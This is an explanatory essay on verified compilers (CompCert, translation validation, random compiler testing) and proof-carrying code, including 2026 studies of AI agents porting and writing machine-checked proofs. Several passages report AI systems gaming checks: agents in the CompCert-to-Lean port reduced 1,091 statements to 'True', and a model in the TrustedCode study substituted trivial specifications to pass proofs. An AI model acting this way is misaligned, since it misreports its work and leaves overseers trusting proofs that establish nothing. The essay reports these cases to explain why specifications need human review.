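The theorem allows CompCert to refuse a program, so a useless compiler that refused every program would also satisfy it. It guarantees nothing about source code that can go wrong. It also covers only what Leroy counts as observable, which excludes how long a program takes to run. Trail of Bits points out that cryptographic code must take the same time whatever its input, because an attacker can otherwise use the differences to guess a password. A compiler could break that property and still satisfy the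 theorem.

Proofs about the source code carry over to the compiled program. If someone has proved that the flap function never allows the flaps at 200 knots or more, the compiled function never allows them at those speeds either. Without a result like this, a compiler bug could make the compiled program violate a property that was proved of the source.

### The passes and the simulation argument

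Proving a whole compiler correct in one step would be very hard, so CompCert works through a series of small translations. The version that Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes has 14 passes and eight intermediate languages between its subset of C and assembly code for PowerPC processors, which are common in aircraft. These are the passes that move from one language to the next:

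| Result | What the pass does |
|---|---|
| C#minor | Simplifies loops and spells out operations that depend on a variable's type |
| Cminor | Decides which variables need a place in memory |
| CminorSel | Picks operations that the processor offers |
| RTL | Turns each function into a graph of simple instructions that can use any number of temporary variables |
| LTL | Gives each temporary variable a register or a slot in memory |
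| LTLin | Puts the graph's instructions in a list |
| Linear | Adds the copying between registers and memory, including around function calls |
| Mach | Lays out the memory that each function uses |
| PowerPC assembly | Writes the processor's own instructions |

The other passes improve the code within one language, for example by computing constant values in advance. Each language has an exact mathematical definition, and each pass has its own proof that it preserves meaning. Running two such passes in sequence also preserves meaning, so the separate proofs combine into a proof for the whole chain.

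Leroy wrote the proofs in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. A person guides Coq through a proof, and a small program inside it then checks the finished proof. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% were the compiler itself and 76% were the proof that it is correct.

The proof for each pass compares the program before and after the pass as both of them run. A state $s$ records where a program has got to and what its variables and memory contain. Leroy defines a relation $s_1 \sim s_2$, meaning that state $s_1$ of the original program matches state $s_2$ of the translated one. He shows that the starting states match and that matching final states give the same result. For every step in between, he shows that

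$$s_1 \sim s_2 \;\wedge\; s_1 \xrightarrow{t} s_1' \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists s_2',\; s_2 \xrightarrow{t} s_2' \;\wedge\; s_1' \sim s_2'$$

where $t$ is the input or output that happens during the step. If the original program takes a step, the translated program can take one with the same input and output, and the two states still match afterwards. Repeating this for each step shows that the two programs match for their entire run.

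Some passes remove instructions, so the translated program sometimes takes no step when the original takes one. If the proof always allowed this, an original program that loops forever could match a translated program that has stopped. Leroy rules this out by assigning each state of the original program a measure, such as a non-negative whole number, that must decrease each time the translated program takes no step. This can therefore happen only a finite number of times in a row.

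### Why the compiled program has to be deterministic

The simulation argument shows that the compiled program can do everything the source program does:

$$S \Downarrow B \;\Longrightarrow\; C \Downarrow B$$

The guarantee needs the opposite direction, that the compiled program does only what the source program can do. Suppose the source always prints 7, but the compiled program sometimes prints 11 instead. The formula above still holds, because the compiled program can do everything the source does, but printing 11 is an error the compiler introduced.

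Determinism closes this gap. A deterministic program has only one possible behavior if its surroundings respond to it in a fixed way, so if the compiled program can print 7, it cannot print anything else. Leroy proved separately that programs in his PowerPC assembly language are deterministic. This was easy because he considered only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time.

He could have proved the required direction without this detour, but that is generally harder, because he would have had to start from each step of the compiled program and work out which part of the source it came from.

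The proof therefore requires the compiled program to be deterministic, but not the compiler. If CompCert produced different binaries from the same source on two runs, the theorem would cover both. An auditor who compares hashes does need a deterministic compiler.

### An unproved method with a proved check

Register allocation is an example of CompCert using a method that nobody has proved correct. A processor has only a few registers, but code in RTL can use any number of temporary variables, so the compiler has to decide which variables share a register and which to keep in slower memory. It builds a graph in which each variable is a point and a line connects any two variables whose values the program needs at the same time. It then assigns each variable a register or memory slot so that no two connected variables get the same one.

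Finding the best assignment is extremely slow for large graphs, so compilers use a heuristic, a method that usually gives a good answer. CompCert's heuristic would be difficult to prove correct. Leroy instead wrote it as ordinary code and added a simple checker, which he did prove correct. The checker tests three conditions:

1. Variables that the program needs at the same time are in different places.
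2. No variable is in a register that the program needs for something else at that moment.
3. Each variable is in the right kind of place, either for whole numbers and memory addresses or for fractions.

If any condition fails, CompCert stops with an error.

Here is a simplified version for the flap function, which takes the values `selected`, `valid` and `knots`. Registers r3 to r5 hold whole numbers, which also stand for true and false, and f1 holds fractions:

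| `selected` | `valid` | `knots` | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| r3 | r4 | f1 | Accepted |
| r4 | r3 | f1 | Accepted |
| r3 | r3 | f1 | Rejected, because the function needs both values |
| r3 | r4 | r5 | Rejected, because `knots` is a fraction |

The two accepted assignments lead to different binaries that behave identically.

Checking each output in this way, instead of proving the translator correct, is called translation validation. A validator is a program that compares a source with its translation and answers true or false. Leroy calls it verified if it comes with a proof that

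$$\mathrm{Validate}(S, C) = \mathrm{true} \;\Longrightarrow\; S \approx C$$

where $S \approx C$ means that $C$ preserves the meaning of $S$. He shows that an unproved compiler combined with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a compiler with a full proof. No validator can recognize every correct translation, because no program can decide in all cases whether two others behave the same. A sound validator therefore has to reject whatever it cannot confirm. If the rejected translation was only an optimization within one language, the compiler can keep the original code and continue.

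Translation validation is the closest precedent for using a language model in a toolchain. If a language model chose the registers instead of the heuristic, an occasional wrong choice would stop the compilation and a poor choice would make the program slower, but neither would produce a program that does the wrong thing. Van Doren's compiler would also be safe as long as it discarded every random choice that failed the check.

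*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a limitation of CompCert's proof. The proof treats the register allocator as a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but real code may not. In the paper's demonstration, a function returns a number that goes up by one with every call. Coq proves that two calls with the same argument give equal results, but the results differ when the program runs. The allocator keeps some information between calls, and Monniaux and Boulmé think it might give different outputs for the same input.

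A language model would do this routinely, so the compiler should call the model once, save the output, and use that copy for both the check and the final program. A second call after the check could return a different assignment, which would then enter the program unchecked.

### Three years of random testing

Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested how well compilers preserve meaning in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes their tool, Csmith, which writes random C programs that each end by printing a number calculated from the program's variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

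This works only if each test program has exactly one correct result. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled function returned true. GCC's developers marked 25 of the reported bugs as release-blocking, their highest priority.

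CompCert had bugs too, some of which silently produced wrong code, but they were in the parts without a proof. According to a passage from the study quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. It lacked the kind of bug that the team had found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

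This is good evidence that the proof made a difference, because the same test found many errors elsewhere. The test didn't cover all of C, though. Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the test could have missed bugs involving these.

### What an auditor still has to trust

A proof in Coq moves the trust to a smaller set of components, known as the trusted computing base. Monniaux and Boulmé examined it in detail, and *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) gives a similar list:

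| Part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Definitions of C and assembly | They may differ from the C standard or from the real processor |
| Steps before the first proved pass | They may misread the source code |
| Steps after the last proved pass | They may write the wrong machine instructions |
| Rules for calling other compilers' code | The two sides may expect data in different places |
| Coq's proof checker | It may accept a false proof |
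| Conversion of the Coq code into a working program | The conversion tool or the OCaml compiler may introduce an error |

Monniaux and Boulmé consider it unlikely that CompCert depends by accident on a bug in Coq's proof checker, even though Coq has had about one critical bug a year. The bug would have to let through a faulty optimization that is also rare enough to escape testing. They are less sure about the tool that converts Coq code into OCaml, because CompCert may be the only large project that uses it, but they know of no case in which the tool made CompCert produce wrong code.

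Leroy thought the definitions were the most delicate part. If the definition of C is wrong, CompCert preserves the wrong meaning, and no proof can reveal the error. The definitions are short compared with the compiler, so experts can read and test them.

Separately, if an attacker had planted Thompson's back door in the OCaml compiler, the CompCert binary could contain it even though CompCert's source had no back door and its proof was correct.

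CompCert is used in critical systems despite these limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that uses CompCert to compile automatically generated C code. Rocq checks the proof again each time someone builds CompCert from source, and the engineers strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

Of the four audit questions, CompCert's theorem best answers the last, which is how the producer (here, the compiler) would behave if asked again. The theorem covers every program that CompCert will ever compile, far more than any number of test runs can show. A regulator also wants to know how a tool will behave before qualifying it.

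The theorem cannot show that a particular binary came from a particular source, so the auditor would still need to rebuild the binary and compare hashes. It also doesn't cover where the source came from or whether it is correct. If the programmer wrote "at most 200" instead of "below 200", the compiled program will have the same mistake.

### Moving CompCert to another proof assistant with coding agents

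Eline notes that very few people use a verified compiler. One reason is the work the proofs require, and in 2026 coding agents took over much of it. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant. One expert directed the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. After about six weeks, the agents had proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list. The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which nearly all were about organizing and reviewing the work and only three gave technical direction.

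The agents first translated the definitions and the statements to be proved, leaving most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translations with the originals and, in their first review, found 1,091 statements translated as just "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, so these statements would have passed every check without establishing anything about the compiler. The project's build had not exposed the problem because it had skipped all the translated files.

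The agents restored the statements and went through another ten broad rounds of review. This stage used about 59% of the recorded tokens, far more than the proofs did. A proof checker confirms only that a proof matches its statement, so someone still has to read the statement.

An auditor doesn't need to check every translated statement. The final theorem connects C to assembly code, and its meaning depends only on its own wording and the definitions it uses. A badly translated intermediate statement might make the work harder, but Lean would not accept a false final theorem because of it. The auditor can therefore concentrate on the final theorem and the definitions of the two languages instead of the port's 392,000 lines.

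Nobody has proved that the Lean version matches the original. Wang and colleagues compared the two compilers on 18,807 random and existing programs with optimization turned on, and the code was identical after each of the nine stages they examined. When they deliberately broke a stage in the Lean version, the comparison always detected the fault. But these tests check the compiler, not the definitions in its theorem, and the review of those definitions was incomplete. In the last round of review of the list of statements, 25 of the 166 parts had no accepted result, and the expert waived some of the planned final checks.

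The researchers then asked three models to make the compiled programs faster without breaking the final theorem. Each model had 24 hours of working time with the Rocq version and 24 with the Lean version. The table shows how much less time the compiled programs took than with the original CompCert:

| Model | 29 small programs, Rocq | 29 small programs, Lean | Ten standard benchmarks, Rocq | Ten standard benchmarks, Lean |
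|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Without human help, GPT-6 Astra invented three optimization passes and proved them correct in Lean. Two of them copy parts of a program so that later passes can improve each copy separately. One proof covers both passes, whichever parts they copy, so the model could change its copying strategy without writing a new proof. Register allocation is split in the same way, with a heuristic that affects speed and a checked part that ensures correctness.

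The results are weaker evidence that Lean itself suits agents better. Each model had only one attempt with each version and could see the programs the researchers measured. The Lean version also took about twice as long to compile a program. The small programs still ran in about 20% less time when compiled with GCC than with the original CompCert.

### A proof written in 96 hours

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used a model to write a new proof rather than port an old one. The proof concerns CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq's language. One CertiCoq pass names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `let y = g(x) in f(y)`.

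Human experts had spent several months proving a related pass correct. Someone had tried to write the proof for this one but set it aside as too complex. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, used the older proof as a template and finished the new one in about 96 hours. People explained ideas to it and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof. The proof is about 7,800 lines long according to the paper's abstract, but about 6,000 according to its introduction.

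The theorem covers only source programs that finish. The older proof also covered programs that run forever, but the model found that the older proof's method did not carry over and proved a counterexample. The gap matters less for Rocq than it would for C, because Rocq normally rejects programs that might never finish.

This was one proof with a close template, and an expert who had helped write that template guided the model. It doesn't show that a model could prove an unfamiliar compiler correct. But nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because Rocq checks the proof the same way no matter who wrote it.

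### Optimizations that a model proposes and a checker accepts

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, put a language model inside the compilation process to try to delay calculations until the program needs the results. Suppose a payment service calls `report(failed, full_history())`, and `report` uses the history only if the payment failed. Fetching the history only then would save time. But if `full_history` also writes to a log, delaying it would change what the program does.

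The model rewrites code in LLVM's intermediate language. A tool called Alive2 then turns the old and new versions into logical formulas and looks for an input on which they behave differently. If it finds one, the model receives the details and tries again. The compiler uses only rewrites that pass.

The researchers observed no change in meaning in any accepted rewrite. The design should produce this result, so it is evidence about Alive2 more than about the model. Alive2 gives a weaker guarantee than CompCert's register checker because it has not itself been formally proved correct and follows loops for only a limited number of iterations.

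The model's optimizations were mostly worse than those of Wyvern, the hand-written optimizer it had learned from. Only 9.8% of the test programs ran at least as fast as with Wyvern, and about 76% ran more slowly. The model was a version of Code Llama, which is old, so a current model might do much better, and the checker would not need to change.

### Why a prompt is not source code

CompCert's theorem compares the compiled program's behavior with what the source allows. To state the same theorem for a language model, someone would have to define which behaviors a prompt allows.

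The payment service's handling of lowercase IBANs shows why this is difficult. If the prompt allows the service either to accept or to refuse them, a program that does either preserves the prompt's meaning, and the theorem doesn't help the team find out which program it has. If the prompt allows only one behavior, someone has to choose it and write it down. According to Van Doren, a prompt with a fully exact meaning would start to look like a programming language, and the team would lose much of the convenience of using a model.

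C also leaves some behavior undefined, but its standard lists the cases. A programmer can check whether a program depends on one of the 191 kinds of undefined behavior, and Csmith's developers could design it to generate programs that avoid them. No such list exists for an English sentence, so the team may discover that a case was left unspecified only when a customer types a lowercase IBAN.

Haldar's answer is to test the generated program, a form of validation that covers only the inputs someone thought to test. A verified validator covers every input, but it needs an exact source to compare the program with.

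The comparison with compilers works much better when a model starts from code. Claude's change to Vendetect replaced one Python function with another that should have behaved the same, so the original function was an exact source to check against. A validator that could handle both functions would have rejected the change. The original program also serves as the source when a model speeds it up or translates it into another language.

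Even then, people may have to decide what the source means. The C standard doesn't define the result of incrementing the largest integer, so the three models' Python translations of Trail of Bits' increment function were acceptable under it. CompCert's stricter definition of C makes that result wrap around to a negative number, so under that definition all three translations are wrong.

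## Proof-carrying code: checking the program instead of its author

The validators in the previous section need an exact source program to compare a translation with. Someone who receives a program from a stranger may have no such source. They can still list what the program must never do, such as read other people's data, and ask for a proof that it never does. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) showed how to do this for machine instructions. The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program, or whether the author could produce the same program again.

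### How the scheme works

The scheme has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It states what a program may do, for example which memory it may read, and what the receiver guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer writes a program and compiles it into machine instructions.
3. The producer computes a logical formula from the instructions and the policy, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
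4. The receiver computes the verification condition again, from the program that arrived.
5. A proof checker on the receiver's computer confirms that the proof is valid and that it proves this formula. The receiver can then run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

The receiver has to compute the formula itself. Otherwise a dishonest producer could send a harmful program with a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 0 = 0.

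Finding a proof may take the producer a long search or help from an expert, but checking one is mechanical. Necula writes proofs in a small formal language in which every proof is an expression and its type is the formula it proves. The checker works out the expression's type and compares it with the verification condition, much as a compiler confirms that a number is not being used as text.

The proof is about the machine instructions, so the receiver doesn't have to trust the producer's compiler. The receiver doesn't need a digital signature either. Necula and Lee point out in an earlier paper on the same idea, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. SolarWinds, for example, signed and shipped the attackers' version of its software.

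### A loop that reads an array

Suppose the payment service lets banks upload small programs that calculate totals from their own payments. The service puts a bank's payments in an array `p` of $n$ numbers, and another bank's payments come next in memory. The policy therefore says that a program may read `p[k]` only if $0 \le k < n$. The service guarantees that $n$ is not negative. One bank sends this program, shown here in readable form instead of machine instructions:

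```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + p[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The loop can run any number of times, so nobody can check its passes one by one. The producer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. Here $0 \le i$ is enough. The receiver doesn't have to trust the invariant, because the verification condition includes the claim that it holds.

The receiver computes the condition by working backward through the body of the loop:

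1. At the end of the body, the invariant must hold again: $0 \le i$.
2. The last line adds 1 to `i`, so before that line the requirement is $0 \le i + 1$.
3. The line before it reads `p[i]`, so the policy adds the requirement $0 \le i < n$.
4. The body runs only when the invariant holds and $i < n$, so the proof may assume both.

The invariant must also hold at the start, when `i` is 0. The whole condition is

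$$n \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le 0 \;\wedge\; \forall i\, \big( 0 \le i \wedge i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i \wedge i < n \wedge 0 \le i + 1 \big)$$

The proof is short. Two of the three requirements on the right repeat the assumptions, and the third holds because adding 1 to a number that isn't negative can't make it negative. On a real processor, very large numbers wrap around, so the proof also has to show that $i + 1$ doesn't, which follows from $i < n$.

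If the author had written `i <= n` in the third line, the formula would assume only $i \le n$ but still require $i < n$. That requirement fails when $i$ equals $n$, which is when the program would read the other bank's first payment. No valid proof would exist, so the checker would reject anything the producer sent.

However, the policy does not require the total to be correct. A program that adds every payment twice has the same verification condition, and the same proof works for it. Necula calls programs with proofs tamper-proof, but only in the sense that any change the checker misses leaves the program obeying the policy. To rule out wrong totals, the service would have to add a postcondition (a statement about the result), such as "`total` equals the sum of the array."

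### The first experiments

Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on every packet of data arriving from the network to decide whether to pass it to an application. The filters run inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the system, where a bad memory access can crash the computer. The standard protection was to interpret each filter and check every memory access as it happened, which was slow.

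They wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor and attached a proof to each:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
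| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. After the one-time check, the filters ran about ten times as fast as the interpreted ones. The last filter in the table made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the researchers' network.

Their theorem prover, which they describe as "admittedly a toy", needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter. When it got stuck, the programmer added another fact about arithmetic. None of the filters contained a loop, but a 39-instruction checksum routine did. Its code and proof together took up 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 milliseconds, but the researchers had to write the loop invariant by hand. They saw the search for invariants as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Necula hoped compilers would solve this by generating a proof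 along with the code, since a compiler already has the information needed to show that its output is safe.

### Making the trusted part smaller

A receiver who uses Necula's scheme still relies on the software that computes the verification condition. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, notes that this software was 23,000 lines of C in one implementation. If it has a bug, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong formula. The receiver also had to trust built-in rules about data types, which people had proved only on paper.

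Appel's version needs neither. The receiver defines in basic logic what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory. An instruction that would break the policy, such as a read from a forbidden address, has no next state in this definition. A state $s$ is then safe if the program can always continue from any state it can reach:

$$\mathrm{safe}(s) \;=\; \forall s'\, \big( s \to^{*} s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists s''\; s' \to s'' \big)$$

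Here $\to$ means one instruction and $\to^{*}$ means any number of them. The producer has to prove this, and any rules about types that the proof uses, from the definitions and ordinary arithmetic. That makes the proofs harder to write, but a producer can invent a new method of proof without asking anyone to trust it.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes such a system for the Sparc processor. The system's trusted computing base is under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java and 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java systems. Of those lines, 1,865 define the logic, the processor and what "safe" means, so most of what a person has to read is specification rather than checker code. The checker uses no libraries and is small enough for someone to inspect its machine instructions, which is one way to rule out the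 kind of compiler-inserted back door Thompson described.

Proofs from such basic principles can become huge. Wu, Appel and Stump later designed a checker that accepts small proofs and still lets a machine check that its rules are sound (*Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*).

The proof assistants that AI systems use today are larger but work on the same principle. In an online discussion, the mathematician Floris van Doorn (2025) gave rough estimates of 20,000 lines for Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and 6,000 to 8,000 lines for the independent checkers. An auditor who doubts one checker can run the same proof through another.

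### An author who never writes the same program twice

Suppose the bank asks a model for its program three times and gets three different loops:

| Run | Loop | What the proof must show for each pass | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts up from 0 while `i < n` | If $0 \le i < n$, then $0 \le i < n$ and $0 \le i + 1$ | Yes |
| 2 | Starts at `n`, subtracts 1, then reads `p[i]`, while `i > 0` | If $0 < i \le n$, then $0 \le i - 1 < n$ and $i - 1 \le n$ | Yes |
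| 3 | Counts up from 0 while `i <= n` | If $0 \le i \le n$, then $0 \le i < n$ and $0 \le i + 1$ | No, it fails at $i = n$ |

The checker accepts the first two programs, although their instructions, invariants and proofs differ, and rejects the third. The service can check all three without the prompt, the seed or access to the model. The model that searched for the proofs can be just as random as the one that wrote the programs, because a proof that passes the checker is valid even if it was found by a lucky guess.

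Only the checker has to be deterministic, which means it must return the same verdict whenever it gets the same program, policy and proof. It can do this because it follows fixed rules and doesn't have to search for a proof. An auditor can repeat the check five years later with those three files and a working checker, even if the provider has retired the model that wrote the program.

When a team rebuilds a program from an informal specification for every release, earlier reviews of the code no longer apply. If every release comes with a proof that it satisfies the same formal policy, a review of the policy stays valid, and the checker verifies the proof for the new code. The releases can still differ in any way that the policy doesn't cover.

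### AI-written programs with proofs in 2026

For decades few people used the scheme for large programs, because writing the proofs took too much work. Language models now do much of that work, and researchers have moved on from safety policies to proofs that a program returns the right results. Such a specification usually has a precondition $P$ on the input and a postcondition $Q$ on the result. For a program $C$, the statement to prove is

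$$\forall x,\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, C(x))$$

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to prove such statements in Lean. One task concerns a function that receives a list in which one number appears once and all the others appear twice, and returns the single number. The system works in two stages:

1. The model proposes several simpler statements, called lemmas, that together imply the goal. Lean checks that they do. A testing tool then tries random inputs on each lemma and discards the whole proposal if one turns out to be false. The model can split the remaining lemmas again.
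2. The model writes a proof for each lemma and revises it according to Lean's error messages.

The researchers used 427 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Verina (introductory programming) | 189 | 68.8% |
| Clever (problems with formal specifications) | 161 | 54.0% |
| AlgoVeri (classical algorithms) | 77 | 62.3% |
| All | 427 | 62.0% |

The successful proofs averaged 130 to 167 lines, depending on the collection, and the longest had 680. The system proved 2.6 times as many tasks as the best of the other models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro. But those two had to write each complete proof in one go, with up to 128 attempts and no chance to correct errors, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of working in steps than of which model is better. Larger agents that can revise their work have since done much more,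 including porting CompCert to Lean.

In all 427 tasks, the model received the program and the specification and only had to find the proof. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, gave an agent only written requirements. The task was to write an interpreter, a program that imitates a processor in software, for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, wrote a plan, then the core of the program in Rocq, formal specifications for each part and the proofs. A tool translated the finished core into C++, and the agent added ordinary code for input and output.

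The whole job took less than 30 minutes without human help. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which became 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 tests, which a model had also written. It didn't crash or hang on any of the 98.2 million inputs that a testing tool generated over 12 hours.

The proofs don't cover the code for input and output or the tool that translates Rocq into C++. The agent also wrote the specifications, so the proofs show that the program matches the agent's own interpretation of the requirements. If the agent misread what an instruction should do, the program, the specification and the proof could all contain the same mistake.

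Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, avoid this problem by starting from existing code. An agent receives a working function $f$ and has to produce a faster one, $f'$, with a proof in Lean that

$$\forall x,\; f(x) = f'(x)$$

The old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. Tests alone are a weak check for this kind of work, because an agent can make the code faster by skipping whatever the tests don't cover. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU programs one optimization system had accepted.

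Agents found faster versions, with proofs, for 156 of the 189 Verina functions. Most gains were small, with a median of about 12%, but one new version ran more than 4,000 times as fast. The original tried every possible selection from a list to find the longest one whose numbers keep increasing, and the agent replaced that search with a table of intermediate results.

The researchers also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and then speed them up. The agents proved 92 rewrites, which made 47 of 51 typical uses of the applications faster than in the first Lean versions. The average speedup across all 51 was about 12%. Only 15 of the rewritten functions were faster than functions in the original programs. Each Lean version was tested against its original but not proved equivalent to it, so an error in the translation could remain despite every later proof.

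The computing time needed depends on how much the model has to search. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026), giving a model five attempts at each of the 189 Verina tasks took between 1.5 and 9 hours on one GPU. That is little computing time, but the study's three specialized provers, which had no way to correct a failed proof, proved only 14% to 16% of the tasks.

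### Specifications that are wrong, trivial or incomplete

A checker confirms that a program meets its specification, so a bad specification can make the proof worthless. For the IBAN check, a model could write the postcondition "the result is either accept or refuse". Every version of the program satisfies that, including one that accepts everything.

The incentive to produce a passing proof can lead a model to write specifications like this. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into the language of Why3, a verification tool, and add specifications. When the model couldn't prove a complicated postcondition, it used the simplest one available instead. The study is small and the model is old, but the same incentive exists for any system that is allowed to change both the proof and the statement being proved. Agents had also reduced many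 statements to "True" during the CompCert port.

Incomplete specifications are harder to notice. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, discuss a function that sorts only every third element of a list, starting with the first. Their specification has three parts:

1. The output contains the same numbers as the input, possibly in a different order.
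2. The elements at all other positions stay where they were.
3. The elements at every third position are in increasing order.

For the input 5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2, the correct output is 2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5. If a model left out the first part of the specification, the output 0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0 would satisfy the rest, and a program that overwrites every third value with zero could come with a valid proof.

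Yang and colleagues measured how often models get specifications right. Six models each wrote specifications in Rocq for 164 short Python tasks. A good specification should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so the researchers used an average of 756 correct examples per task and ten wrong ones, which they made by introducing small errors into the reference program. A model then tried to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts each example. These are the results for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview:

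| Check | Specifications that passed, out of 164 |
|---|---|
| Valid Rocq | 128 |
| Accepts the first correct example | 100 |
| Accepts all the correct examples | 46 |
| Also accepts none of the wrong examples, as far as the model could prove | 46 |

The final score is 28%, and the other five models scored between 1% and 15%. These scores understate the quality of the specifications, because the prover was evidently too weak in many cases. Experts had also written specifications for all 164 tasks, and only 50 of those passed the third check with the same model as prover. Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is reliable evidence, while a failed one may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover wasn't good enough.

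All 46 specifications that accepted the correct examples also passed the last check. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the tasks were simple and the check often relied on the model's own judgment that a specification rejected an example. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

A team can also use this kind of test to catch bad specifications before asking for a proof, by trying each specification on outputs known to be right or wrong. One wrong output, such as the list with the zeros, would have exposed the missing line. Writing specifications by hand still takes a lot of work, and the experts needed several person-weeks for 164 short tasks.

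Another answer is to let the user confirm the specification in a form they can read. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Astrogator expresses the user's request in a formal language that resembles English, and the user checks this version before the system verifies any code. The check is useful because a request such as "create a file at /some/path" leaves out who should own the file and what it should contain.

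On 21 tasks, Astrogator confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Some of the errors would be easy for a person to miss. For example, some programs changed a setting called `key` by searching for any line starting with `key`, so they could also overwrite `keys`. Ansible's narrow purpose makes a readable formal language possible. The same approach would be much harder for a general language such as Python.

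Fang and Xiong's agent has a simpler safeguard. It is supposed to stop and ask the user when the requirements leave a choice open, such as whether a number can be negative, but this helps only if the agent detects the gap.

### Properties nobody stated

A specification can describe a program's results completely and still leave out other important behavior. The bank's program might return the right total, as specified, but also copy every payment to a public log or take an hour to run. It might also take slightly longer for large payments, which would reveal their size to anyone who timed it.

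Even a simple instruction in Fang and Xiong's interpreter needs a detailed specification. One RISC-V instruction jumps to a new address and saves the old position in a register. A specification could state the new address and the saved value correctly and still allow the program to corrupt another register. The agent also had to prove that all other registers, the memory and several other parts of the machine stay the same.

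Necula's original approach partly addresses this, because a safety policy lists what a program may do and forbids everything else. The bank's program can't read another bank's data, even by a method that nobody at the payment service thought of. Appel's system applies the same principle to the processor, so a program may use only the instructions that the receiver has defined. A list of desired results doesn't give this protection, so an auditor should ask for both a specification of the results and a policy that limits which data the program can reach.

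Limits of this kind work only for actions that the formal model includes. Ye and colleagues leave out functions that read files or call code in other languages, because Lean doesn't define what those do. Their proofs also have to leave out running time, because the goal is to change it. Necula and Lee suggested policies for further properties, such as requiring a program to release any lock it takes on shared data, but someone still has to think of each kind of property and write it down.

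### Proofs that break when the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. When a programmer refactors the code, reorganizing it without changing what it does, the old proof may no longer work. To measure how often this happens, Mandiga and Li made 458 altered versions of the Verina programs, with five kinds of small change, and used Lean to prove that each behaves exactly like the original. They then checked the old proofs, unaltered, against the new versions.

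The table shows the share of proofs that still worked. People wrote the proofs in the second column, and the other columns are for specialized provers:

| Change | Human proofs | DeepSeek-Prover 7B | Goedel-Prover 8B | Goedel-Prover 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole calculation into a helper function | 2.2% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
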